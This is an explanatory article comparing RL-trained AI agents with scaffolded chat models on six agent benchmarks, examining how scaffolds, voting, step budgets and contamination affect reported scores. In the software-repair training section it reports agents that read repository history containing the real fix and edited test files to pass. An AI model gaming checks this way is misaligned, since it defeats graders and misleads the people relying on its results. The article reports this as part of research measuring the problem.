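# Agent benchmark results: RL-trained agents compared with scaffolded chat models

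## The six benchmarks, trained agents and scaffolds

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it act, for example by running a search, clicking a button or editing a file. The model itself only takes in text or images and produces text, and the scaffold provides everything else, from the browser to the rule that ends the task. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Much of the argument about agents since January 2025 has drawn on six of them: SWE-bench Verified, GAIA, BrowseComp, OSWorld, WebArena and Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the high scores came from agents whose models had practised whole tasks in training, and others came from general-purpose models with better scaffolds.

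Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A higher score on any of the six benchmarks can therefore come from a better model, a better scaffold or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run the same cycle. The model reads the current state of its environment (a web page, a screenshot, the output of the last command) along with the task and a record of its earlier steps. It then writes an action in a format the scaffold can parse. A tool runs the action, the scaffold adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the scaffold stops it.

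*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the agent's task formally. At step t, the agent picks an action aₜ based on the instruction i, the current observation oₜ, and the history of its actions and observations. The action moves the website into a new state, which yields the next observation, oₜ₊₁. At the end, a reward function checks the whole sequence of actions and states against the instruction, for example by checking that an order the user wanted to place exists. The model receives only observations, not the state itself, and whoever builds the scaffold chooses what an observation contains. In WebArena it can be the page's raw code, a screenshot, or a compact outline of the page's buttons, links and text.

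A better scaffold can improve an agent. SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming tasks, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors, and a search tool. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), these tools work better than ordinary shell commands. Designers can also change how the scaffold organizes the work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three designs: the standard one, ReAct, in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting; one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater; and one that writes a complete plan before using any tool.

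Even a single instruction in the prompt counts as part of the scaffold. Zhou and colleagues at first told their agents to stop if a task looked impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without the instruction, the same model's success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

The other way is to train the model on the work itself. In end-to-end reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts whole multi-step tasks with tools, and a grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make successful sequences of actions more likely. Agents trained this way include those in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which does research on the web, and OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which operates a screen with a virtual mouse and keyboard. According to the system card for the first, OpenAI's *deep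 research*, a second model graded each response against a known answer or, for open-ended tasks, a rubric. A chat model has been trained for general conversation or reasoning, but not specifically for the agent task in question.

The case for training is that a system gets good at whatever its developers optimise. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the team argued that optimising directly for the desired outcome gives much better results than combining models that nobody optimised for the whole task. The case for scaffolds is mostly practical, since a team can build one without access to the model's weights and put a newer model inside it later. The two approaches overlap, because a trained agent also needs a scaffold, often a plain one, to provide a browser, a set of tools and a stopping rule.

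### What the benchmarks measure

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from twelve popular open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue report and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch. The patch counts as correct if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. According to Brand and Denain, annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. These estimates may be optimistic. When the research organisation METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The projects and their fixes are public, so the benchmark has a high risk of contamination, meaning that its questions or answers may be in a model's training data or in pages the agent can reach during the test.

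GAIA is a set of 466 questions that are easy to understand and tedious to answer. One requires the agent to find, on a US government website, how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) sorts the questions into three levels, which take roughly up to five steps, five to ten steps, and any number of steps. A program compares the agent's short answer with the reference answer, allowing only for differences in format. People took about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex, and got 92% right.

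The GAIA team withheld the answers to 300 questions, which form the test set. The validation set in current use has 165 questions (53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3), and its answers are public. An agent with web search could find them, as *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) acknowledges about its own validation results. Teams still report validation scores. *Agent KB* (2025) does so partly because most earlier systems had, which keeps the comparisons consistent but does not reduce the risk of contamination.

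BrowseComp tests persistence in searching. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, it has 1,266 questions, each with one short answer that a grader can check against a reference. The question writers started from a fact and combined several of its characteristics into a question whose answer was hard to find. They aimed for problems that would take most people more than ten minutes, and confirmed that the answer did not appear on the first results page of five different Google searches. They also kept only questions that a handful of OpenAI's models, including an early version of the Deep Research model, failed to answer. Low scores for those models therefore partly reflect how OpenAI chose the questions.

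OSWorld gives the agent a virtual Linux computer and an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. A script then checks only the final state of the machine. The original *OSWorld* benchmark had 369 tasks, of which people could complete about 72%. Most evaluations now use 361, because the other eight require Google Drive accounts. A review by the research group Epoch AI found that the median task needs about six actions, and only 12% need more than 20. People took a median of about two minutes per task.

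According to Epoch AI, OSWorld's maintainers revised most of the instructions in July 2025 and have since changed about another 10%, so older and newer scores may come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI also found that about 15% of the tasks need only a text terminal, and that a script can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Agents with code-execution tools score considerably higher on the public leaderboard than agents that only click and type, and that advantage can come from the scaffold.

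WebArena has 812 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues generated from 241 templates. The agent works on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code repository and a store's management pages. Typical tasks are finding when the user last bought shampoo and deleting one reviewer's comments. Programs check the answer or the resulting state of the site, and a language model judges answers whose wording can vary. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks, taking 110 seconds per task on average.

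Humanity's Last Exam, unlike the other five benchmarks, has no environment to act in. It has 2,500 expert-level questions, 41% of them in mathematics. About 24% are multiple choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer, which a language model checks. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, rejected questions that leading models could already answer and kept a private set to detect overfitting to the public one. Length here means how much the model writes before it answers. Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and then fell. The exam becomes an agent task only when a scaffold adds search or code, so comparing an agent that has a browser with a chat model that doesn't changes both the model and its tools.

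### Attempts, votes and step budgets

Three measurement choices can move a score on these benchmarks while the model stays exactly as it was.

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with one attempt at each. Because a model's output is partly random, the score varies between runs. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of GAIA's 165 validation questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score between runs would be almost 4 percentage points. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, while publishing only the best run inflates the score.

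Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. In *OpenCUA* (2025), the open model OpenCUA-32B scored 34.2% at pass@1 on the revised OSWorld and 45.6% at pass@3. Some scaffolds also generate several candidate solutions internally but submit only the one they pick as best, so the result can look like a single attempt. For this reason, Brand and Denain recommend watching scores from a single run through the task.

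With cons@64, the system attempts each question 64 times and submits the most common answer. This helps when the model's wrong answers vary, and it requires answers short enough to compare. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over dozens of different mistakes, a single attempt will usually fail, but the most common answer will almost always be correct. If it instead gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the most common answer will almost always be wrong. On GAIA, OpenAI reported that the same Deep Research model scored 67.36% at pass@1 and 72.57% at cons@64.

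The step budget is the maximum number of actions an agent may take on a task. In *OpenCUA*'s tests on OSWorld, Claude 4 Sonnet gained 12.7 points when the budget rose from 15 steps to 50, then lost 2.4 points between 50 and 100. A budget of 15 steps can be too small even though the median task needs only six, because that figure assumes no mistakes, and agents click on the wrong thing, go back and repeat themselves. Beyond 50, additional steps often don't help because the models are poor at detecting their own mistakes and deciding when to stop.

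Results differ on longer tasks. On *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly with 100 steps and 76.5% with 200. Published results for OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld, use a budget of 500 steps. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) notes that in those results GPT-5.5 executed its actions in batches while the Claude models took them one at a time, so equal step budgets may not have allowed equal amounts of work.

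### Dividing a gain between model and scaffold

Write s(M, H) for the score of model M in scaffold H, and let H include the step budget and any voting. A headline comparison sets a new model in a new scaffold against an old model in an old one:

gain = s(M₁, H₁) − s(M₀, H₀)

Two things have changed and there is one number. To divide the gain, someone has to run at least one of the mixed combinations, the old model in the new scaffold or the new model in the old scaffold. Here is an invented example in which all four scores are known:

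| | Old scaffold (H₀) | New scaffold (H₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (M₀) | 10 | 30 |
| New model (M₁) | 15 | 50 |

The score rises 40 points, from 10 to 50. If the scaffold changes first, the old model's score goes from 10 to 30, and replacing the model then raises it to 50, so the scaffold and the training each account for 20 points. If the model changes first, the score goes from 10 to 15, and the new scaffold then raises it to 50, so the training accounts for 5 points and the scaffold for 35.

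Both divisions are correct. They differ because the new scaffold is worth 20 points to the old model and 35 to the new one. The difference, 15 points, is the interaction:

s(M₁, H₁) − s(M₀, H₁) − s(M₁, H₀) + s(M₀, H₀) = 50 − 30 − 15 + 10 = 15

Those 15 points appear only when the new model and the new scaffold are combined, so they are credited to whichever change is made second. Averaging the two orders gives 27.5 points to the scaffold and 12.5 to training, but that split is a convention. The order would not matter if the two changes did not interact, but in real agents they seem to. Starace found that the choice of scaffold moved GAIA scores by as much as 28 points, and by amounts that varied with the model.

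An experiment that reports only one mixed score gives one of the two divisions and leaves the interaction unknown. Some leaderboards fix the scaffold, which allows comparisons within a single column of the table. The main SWE-bench leaderboard accepts any system, but its "bash only" version runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, so differences between entries that use the same version of that scaffold come from the models.

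Mixed scores are also hard to interpret because developers tune models to particular scaffolds. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools in their setup at all, and so failed the task. A trained agent that scores badly in an unfamiliar scaffold may have learned little, or it may just be writing its commands in the wrong format. The new model also has to be the old model with further training. If it started from a stronger base, the difference down the column includes the improvements in that base, and calling it a training effect overstates the effect of the agent training.

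## What companies reported for trained agents

OpenAI launched its two best-known trained agents, Computer-Using Agent and Deep Research, on January 23 and February 2, 2025. Both set records on public benchmarks, but neither announcement compared the same model before and after agent training. The announcements compared the agents with other companies' models or older OpenAI models, which ran in different scaffolds.

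### Humanity's Last Exam

OpenAI reported that Deep Research correctly answered 26.6% of Humanity's Last Exam, which then had more than 3,000 questions. In the same table, GPT-4o scored 3.3%, o1 9.1%, DeepSeek-R1 9.4%, and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting 13.0%. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 answered only the text questions because they cannot read images. Deep Research had a browser and a Python tool, while the news article *Agents Go Deep* reports that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had no tools.

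The 17.5-point gap between o1 and Deep Research reflects several changes. OpenAI built Deep Research on an early version of o3, a newer model than o1. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company then used reinforcement learning on browsing datasets made for this training to teach the model to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python. Deep Research also had those tools during the exam, and o1 did not.

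Later results give a rough idea of how much tools alone raise scores on this exam. R&D World (2026) compiled developers' figures for four models with and without tools. Tools added 10.8 points for GPT-5.5, 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, 7.9 for Claude Mythos Preview and 5.5 for Claude Mythos 5. Gains of that size would account for roughly a third to two-thirds of Deep Research's lead over o1. This estimate is loose because how much a browser helps depends on the model using it. A newer base model can also raise scores by a similar amount. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 17.7% without tools, about eight points above the original.

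That updated R1 later passed Deep Research's score without any agent training. In July 2025, Chai, Tang and colleagues put it in a scaffold called X-Masters and reached 32.1% (*SciMaster*). Because R1 had not learned to use tools and often followed instructions poorly, the scaffold starts the model's reasoning with a few first-person sentences saying, in effect, that it can reach the outside world by writing Python. The scaffold runs any code the model writes, which can call a web search or a page reader, and pastes the result back into the reasoning.

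X-Masters also spends many attempts on each question. Five runs answer it independently, and five critics correct those answers. Five rewriters then each read all the corrected answers and write a new one, and a selector picks the answer to submit. Chai and colleagues measured accuracy after each stage:

| Stage added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| R1 without tools | 17.7 |
| Tools | 21.1 |
| Critics | 25.0 |
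| Rewriters | 30.6 |
| Selector | 32.1 |

Tools added 3.4 points and repeated attempts added 11. A single attempt with tools scored 5.5 points below Deep Research, while the full sixteen-run procedure scored 5.5 points above it. The comparison somewhat favours X-Masters, because its 2,518 questions (from an earlier, larger version of the exam) were all text, while Deep Research's score includes questions with images. Even so, a scaffold matched the trained agent by using more computation per question. Chai and colleagues still plan to train a model end to end to do what X-Masters does.

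### GAIA

OpenAI published its GAIA results by level:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 | 63.64 |
| Deep Research, pass@1 | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.6 | 67.36 |
| Deep Research, cons@64 | 78.66 | 73.21 | 58.03 | 72.57 |

OpenAI did not name the earlier system in the table. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on another GAIA agent, lists the same four numbers for h2oGPTe, an agent that the software company H2O.ai built around Claude 3.5. Deep Research therefore broke a record set by a scaffold around a general model.

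Deep Research broke the record by only about six of the 165 validation questions. The previous record of 63.64% is 105 correct answers, and Deep Research's 67.36% is about 111. The second figure is not a whole number of questions, which suggests an average over several runs. More than half of the lead came from Level 1, the easiest. On Level 3, where long sequences of steps should matter most, Deep Research was ahead by between one and two questions out of 26.

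If the 165 questions are a sample of all the questions GAIA's writers could have asked, each score has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, which is also the size of Deep Research's lead. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both systems answered the same questions. Suppose Deep Research alone was right on 18 questions and the other system alone was right on 12. Two equally good systems would split those 30 questions at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* gives a 95% interval of 68.0% to 81.1% for its own agent's score of 75.2%. Repeated runs of that agent varied much less, with 44, 43, 43 and 43 correct answers out of 53 at Level 1, so most of the uncertainty comes from which questions are on the test.

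Majority voting at cons@64 gained Deep Research between eight and nine questions, more than its entire lead over H2O.ai. *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard* (McKinney, 2024) describes a majority vote over three samples in the company's GAIA runs, so OpenAI's table may well compare a single attempt by Deep Research with a three-sample vote by H2O.ai.

McKinney's post reported a score of 65% on GAIA's 300-question test set about six weeks before Deep Research appeared. H2O.ai's main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had not fine-tuned. It used one agent that wrote code, with what McKinney called minimal scaffolding, so that accuracy would rise as the underlying models improved. A later version with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75% on the test set, but H2O.ai had also improved the agent's browser and search tools by then, so this is another gain that can't be attributed to the model alone.

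H2O.ai preferred the test set because the validation set was contaminated. It blocked websites known to carry the validation answers, but found that the underlying models had memorised some of the material. The models also sometimes made suspiciously good guesses about where to look. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the answers had leaked and also blocked several sites, though this doesn't stop a model from using answers it saw in training.

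Two other teams scored lower on the test set than on validation. JoyAgent fell from 75.2% to 67.1%. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists Trase's agent at 70.3% on validation, and Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again* reports 66.78% on the test set. Such drops could come from contamination or from tuning a scaffold on questions whose answers its developers can see. H2O.ai's agent scored slightly higher on the test set (65%) than on validation (63.64%). OpenAI published only a validation score for Deep Research, so its 67.36% and H2O.ai's 75% are results on different questions.

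A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to reproduce Deep Research within 24 hours of its launch. *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reported that the team's agent, using OpenAI's o1, answered 91 questions in the validation set correctly (55.15%). The team took a simple text-only browser and a file reader from Microsoft's Magentic-One agent, which had scored about 46%, and had the model write its actions as Python code. When the model instead wrote each action as a structured JSON record, the more common format, the same setup scored 33%.

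OpenAI attributed Deep Research's results to training, which it said had taught the model to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it found. Hugging Face credited most of its own improvement to code actions, and described Deep Research as a language model plus an undisclosed "agentic framework". Hugging Face had better evidence, since it had changed the action format and measured a loss of 22 points. But it measured that loss in its own agent, so the result is weak evidence about why Deep Research answered 20 more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* pointed to the o3 model that OpenAI had trained for web tasks, while Hugging Face suspected that OpenAI's browser was helping, and both could have contributed.

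Within months, scaffolds with newer general models had caught up. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports 64.24% for OpenHands-Versa, a single agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. JoyAgent scored 75.2% with Claude 4 and o4-mini. Scores for the same scaffold can differ considerably between papers. OWL, a scaffold in which several agents work together, scores 69.1% in *JoyAgent-JDGenie* and 58.18% in the OpenHands-Versa paper, which tested OWL's role-playing version.

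### BrowseComp

The largest gap between Deep Research and a chat model was on BrowseComp. Deep Research scored 51.5%, o1 without browsing about 10%, and GPT-4o with browsing close to zero. GPT-4o's result shows that a browser alone was not enough to do well, at least for that model. o1's score reflects what it could recall or work out.

OpenAI had trained Deep Research for the kind of search that BrowseComp tests. A high score is good evidence that the training worked for such searches, but weaker evidence about research in general, which may not have a short answer. However, the way OpenAI selected the questions put Deep Research at a disadvantage.

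Comparing Deep Research with o3 is more informative. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published scores, lists o3 at 49.7%, less than two points behind Deep Research. With 1,266 questions, chance could easily produce that difference. The small gap is also weak evidence that Deep Research's special browsing training added little, because OpenAI built Deep Research on an early version of o3, not the released one. The released o3 was also made to use tools, and OpenAI may have put much of the same kind of training into both.

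### Computer-Using Agent on OSWorld and WebArena

Computer-Using Agent combines GPT-4o's ability to read images with reinforcement learning, and it works only from screenshots. OpenAI compared it with the best earlier agents that used a screen in the same way, and with agents built specially for browsers:

| | Computer-Using Agent | Best earlier screen agent | Best earlier browser agent | People |
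|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1 | 22.0 | – | 72.4 |
| WebArena | 58.1 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 78.2 |
| WebVoyager | 87.0 | 56.0 | 87.0 | – |

OpenAI's agent beat the earlier OSWorld record by 16 points, or about 59 tasks, which is far too large a lead to be chance. Anthropic's computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet held that record, so the comparison is between two companies' computer-use models. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning added to GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not report GPT-4o's score in the same scaffold.

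Step limits also complicate the comparison. OpenAI noted that its agent succeeded more often when allowed more steps, and it charted both systems at different limits, but the results table gives one score per system without the limit used. Raising the limit alone can add many points, as it did in *OpenCUA*'s tests. OpenAI's model also scored lower in a later re-run on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the benchmark.

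The prompt also helped the agent. In a sample OSWorld task on OpenAI's page, the user's request is followed by a list of tips. They include the computer's password and advice to copy and paste long text instead of retyping it, stay on a website that is already open, and state explicitly when a task is infeasible. They also tell the agent not to ask for confirmation. OpenAI had trained the model to ask before taking actions with outside effects, such as submitting an order, but nobody is there to reply in an automatic test, so the prompt had to override that training.

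OpenAI's own trials show how much the details of a request can matter. The agent succeeded at finding a concert hall in London on a booking site in 8 of 10 tries when the request gave exact hours and suggested checking the site's filters, but in only 3 of 10 without those hints. Ten tries is a small sample, but OpenAI listed this among the tasks where the agent does well only with detailed hints.

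On WebArena, Computer-Using Agent beat earlier screen agents by about 22 points and the best existing browser agent by one. One point is about eight of the 812 tasks, which could easily be chance, and the scores were identical on WebVoyager, a test on live websites. The new agent was therefore no better than the best browser agent on web tasks. Matching it from screenshots is still a real achievement, because browser agents can read a page's underlying text and structure. The same interface also works on desktop programs.

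### Scores in late 2026

Developers have since reported far higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp than they did at the 2025 launches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports 91.5% on BrowseComp for the new model, against 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. OpenAI's results table has no row for GAIA or WebArena, and its main computer-use test is OSWorld 2.0. GAIA scores now come mostly from scaffold builders. In June 2026, the top entry on GAIA's test-set leaderboard, a scaffold around general models from Anthropic and OpenAI, reached 93%, about the same score as the people who first tried the questions.

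These results no longer compare trained agents with chat models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as combining advances in computer use with targeted training for professional environments, and sells it as its general model. The scaffold still affects scores. In R&D World's table, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents share the work. This 5.3-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in OpenAI's BrowseComp row.

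Test conditions on Humanity's Last Exam have also become stricter. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it blocked a list of websites that discuss the exam, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the model card. A second model checked every transcript for signs that the agent had retrieved an answer, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. The agent could search, fetch pages and run code. The scaffold condensed the agent's working record every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of three million tokens.

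A recent result on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, shows how much a headline score can depend on the scaffold. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where the model can carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, and 99.9% in a scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's launch table lists the 99.9%, with a footnote about the changed settings.

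### The missing runs

None of the launch results includes the mixed scores needed to divide its gain. The runs that would separate training from the rest are specific, and for the most part easy to describe:

| Launch result | OpenAI's comparison | Missing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 26.6% | o1 without tools, 9.1% | The early o3, before browsing training, with the same tools; Deep Research without tools |
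| GAIA, 67.36% | Claude 3.5 in H2O.ai's scaffold, 63.64% | The early o3 in Deep Research's scaffold; Deep Research's model in H2O.ai's scaffold |
| BrowseComp, 51.5% | o1 without browsing, about 10% | The early o3, before browsing training, with the same browser |
| OSWorld, 38.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22.0% | GPT-4o in the same scaffold, with the same prompt and step budget |

Testing o1 in Deep Research's scaffold would also help, by showing how well an older model could perform with the same tools. It would not isolate the effect of training, because OpenAI made Deep Research by further training a different model.

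OpenAI had the means to do at least some of this. In the safety tests for Deep Research's system card, it ran the model with and without browsing and modified the scaffolds to suit different kinds of question. In the launch post, it didn't publish a similar breakdown for Humanity's Last Exam or GAIA. Outside researchers couldn't do the missing runs at the time, because OpenAI released Deep Research inside ChatGPT and Computer-Using Agent inside its Operator product, each with the scaffold attached.

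## Experiments that train one model and keep the scaffold fixed

Researchers who have a model's weights can do the kind of run that OpenAI left out. They score an open model in a scaffold, train it there with end-to-end RL, and score it again in the same scaffold. The difference between the two scores, s(M₁, H) − s(M₀, H), is the training effect in scaffold H. Several teams have done this on SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and a subset of WebArena. Their gains range from less than one point to 36 points, and the largest came where the untrained model could barely use the scaffold.

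### How a training run works

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and 36,884 candidate software-repair tasks. They removed tasks that would not run or that a program could not grade reliably, then had another model try each remaining task four times. They kept the 2,699 tasks that it solved one, two or three times. None of these tasks came from the projects in SWE-bench Verified.

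At each training step, the model makes eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. Every attempt gets a fresh copy of the code, and the scaffold runs as it normally would. In OpenHands SDK, one of their scaffolds, this took about 15 minutes per attempt. A program then runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

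Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the model's text from successful attempts more likely and its text from failed attempts less likely. Text from the tools does not count toward the update. A clipping rule keeps any single update small.

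If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In the OpenHands SDK run, such tasks rose from 44.7% of tasks in the first pass through the data to 51.4% in the third. The choice of tasks therefore matters, and the model did not improve when Du and colleagues trained it on a random sample of unscreened tasks.

The automatic check also needs protection, because a patch that passes by cheating gets the same reward as a real repair. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found that agents read the project's history, which can contain the real fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, and edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. The team now hides the history and withholds the tests until the agent has finished.

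### Software repair

Du and colleagues trained the same starting model separately in three scaffolds: OpenHands SDK, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, ran a smaller version of the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, using 293 training tasks and four scaffolds. One was OpenAI's Codex, and another was Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own developers. The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

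| Model | Scaffold | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OpenHands SDK | 64.0 | 70.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Claude Code | 62.4 | 68.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OpenCode | 57.2 | 66.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 |

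The larger model's reported gains are probably a little too high, because each "after" score is the model's best on SWE-bench Verified during the run. Du and colleagues tested the OpenHands SDK model 26 times. Its score rose from 63.8% on the first test to 68.6% on the last, a gain of 4.8 points, compared with 6.4 when using its best score. Du and colleagues also did only one training run per scaffold, so nobody knows how much the gains would vary between runs.

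The trained model worked more carefully. In OpenHands SDK, it reread a file after editing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%, and looked at about seven files before its first edit instead of three or four. It also averaged 83 turns per attempt instead of 47 and wrote about twice as much text. Keeping the scaffold fixed therefore doesn't keep the amount of computation fixed, and some of the training effect may come from the extra work. Most of the improvement was in consistency. The share of training tasks solved in all eight attempts rose by 11.1 points, while the share solved at least once rose by 4.7.

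Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained a model on software repair without an agent loop. The model received a bug report and some files that might need changing, and wrote a fix without using any tools. A second model judged the fix, since most of the tasks had no environment in which to run tests. Yang and colleagues then scored the model in a similar fixed workflow, Agentless Mini, and in the OpenHands agent scaffold:

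| | Agentless Mini (%) | OpenHands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 41.9 | 49.8 |
| After RL | 44.3 | 50.8 |

These four scores are enough to divide the gain between training and the scaffold. Training added 2.4 points in the fixed workflow and 1.0 in OpenHands. Moving from the workflow to OpenHands added 7.9 points before training and 6.5 after it. Yang and colleagues conclude that better code repair carries over to agent scaffolds. However, the 1.0-point gain in OpenHands is only five of the 500 tasks, which could be chance even though each score averages four attempts.

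### Computer and browser use

Teams training agents to operate a screen or a browser usually start with supervised fine-tuning and then apply RL. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate recorded successful attempts, often by stronger models. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) use this approach for OSWorld. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 human-checked WebArena tasks.

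| Benchmark | Model | Untrained (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Qwen2.5-14B | 15.2 | 31.9 | 45.8 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4 | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1 | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| WebArena-Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5 | 20.6 | 44.8 |

In ComputerRL, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 16.7 points of the 30.6-point gain and RL for the other 13.9. The first phase of RL raised the score from 31.9% to 42.0%, but the model's choices became less varied and it stopped improving. Lai and colleagues then fine-tuned it on successful attempts saved from different points in the run. The score barely changed (41.5%), but the model tried a wider range of actions, and a second phase of RL raised the score to 45.8%. With GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking as the starting model, the same method reached 48.9%.

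The OpenForgeRL gain may be slightly too low, because the untrained model had a budget of 50 steps and the trained versions had 30.

In WebAgent-R1, the trained 8B model scored higher than OpenAI's o3, which got 39.4% with prompting alone. The lead is about nine tasks out of 165, so it could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues also tried RL on the 3B model without supervised fine-tuning, and its score fell slightly from 6.1%. The model kept writing incomplete actions, such as a command without its required arguments, and it almost never completed a task, so the algorithm had few successes to reinforce.

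### Web research

The evidence for web research is weaker. *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train several open reasoning models to search the web, read pages and run Python. The best model, trained from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored 28.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Deep Research scored 26.6%, but on a set that included images. The training questions were synthetic, and difficult enough that Deep Research answered fewer than 65% of the short-answer ones correctly.

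Measuring how much RL contributed to the final score of 28.7% requires a score for the untrained gpt-oss-20b in the same scaffold. Nguyen and colleagues had put considerable work into that scaffold. It let the model delete old tool results when its memory filled up, and it repaired badly formatted tool calls or requested them again. For the Qwen models, it also packed the whole history into a single message, because those models worked better that way.

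Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi-Researcher agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, mainly through end-to-end RL. The training effect was 18.3 points if both scores came from the same scaffold and tools, but some of the gain came from the search tool if the model didn't have one when it scored 8.6%.

### Moving a trained model to another scaffold

A model trained in one scaffold may learn general skills or habits that only help in that scaffold. Du and colleagues did not test their trained models in the scaffolds used to train the others, but they did test KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another team made by further training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It beat its starting model by 3.4 points in Claude Code and 4.2 in OpenCode, but scored 0.4 points lower in OpenHands SDK. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that a gain in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

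That is thin evidence, since 0.4 points is two tasks. KAT-Coder also may not have been trained in a single scaffold. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites it among projects that varied the scaffold during training.

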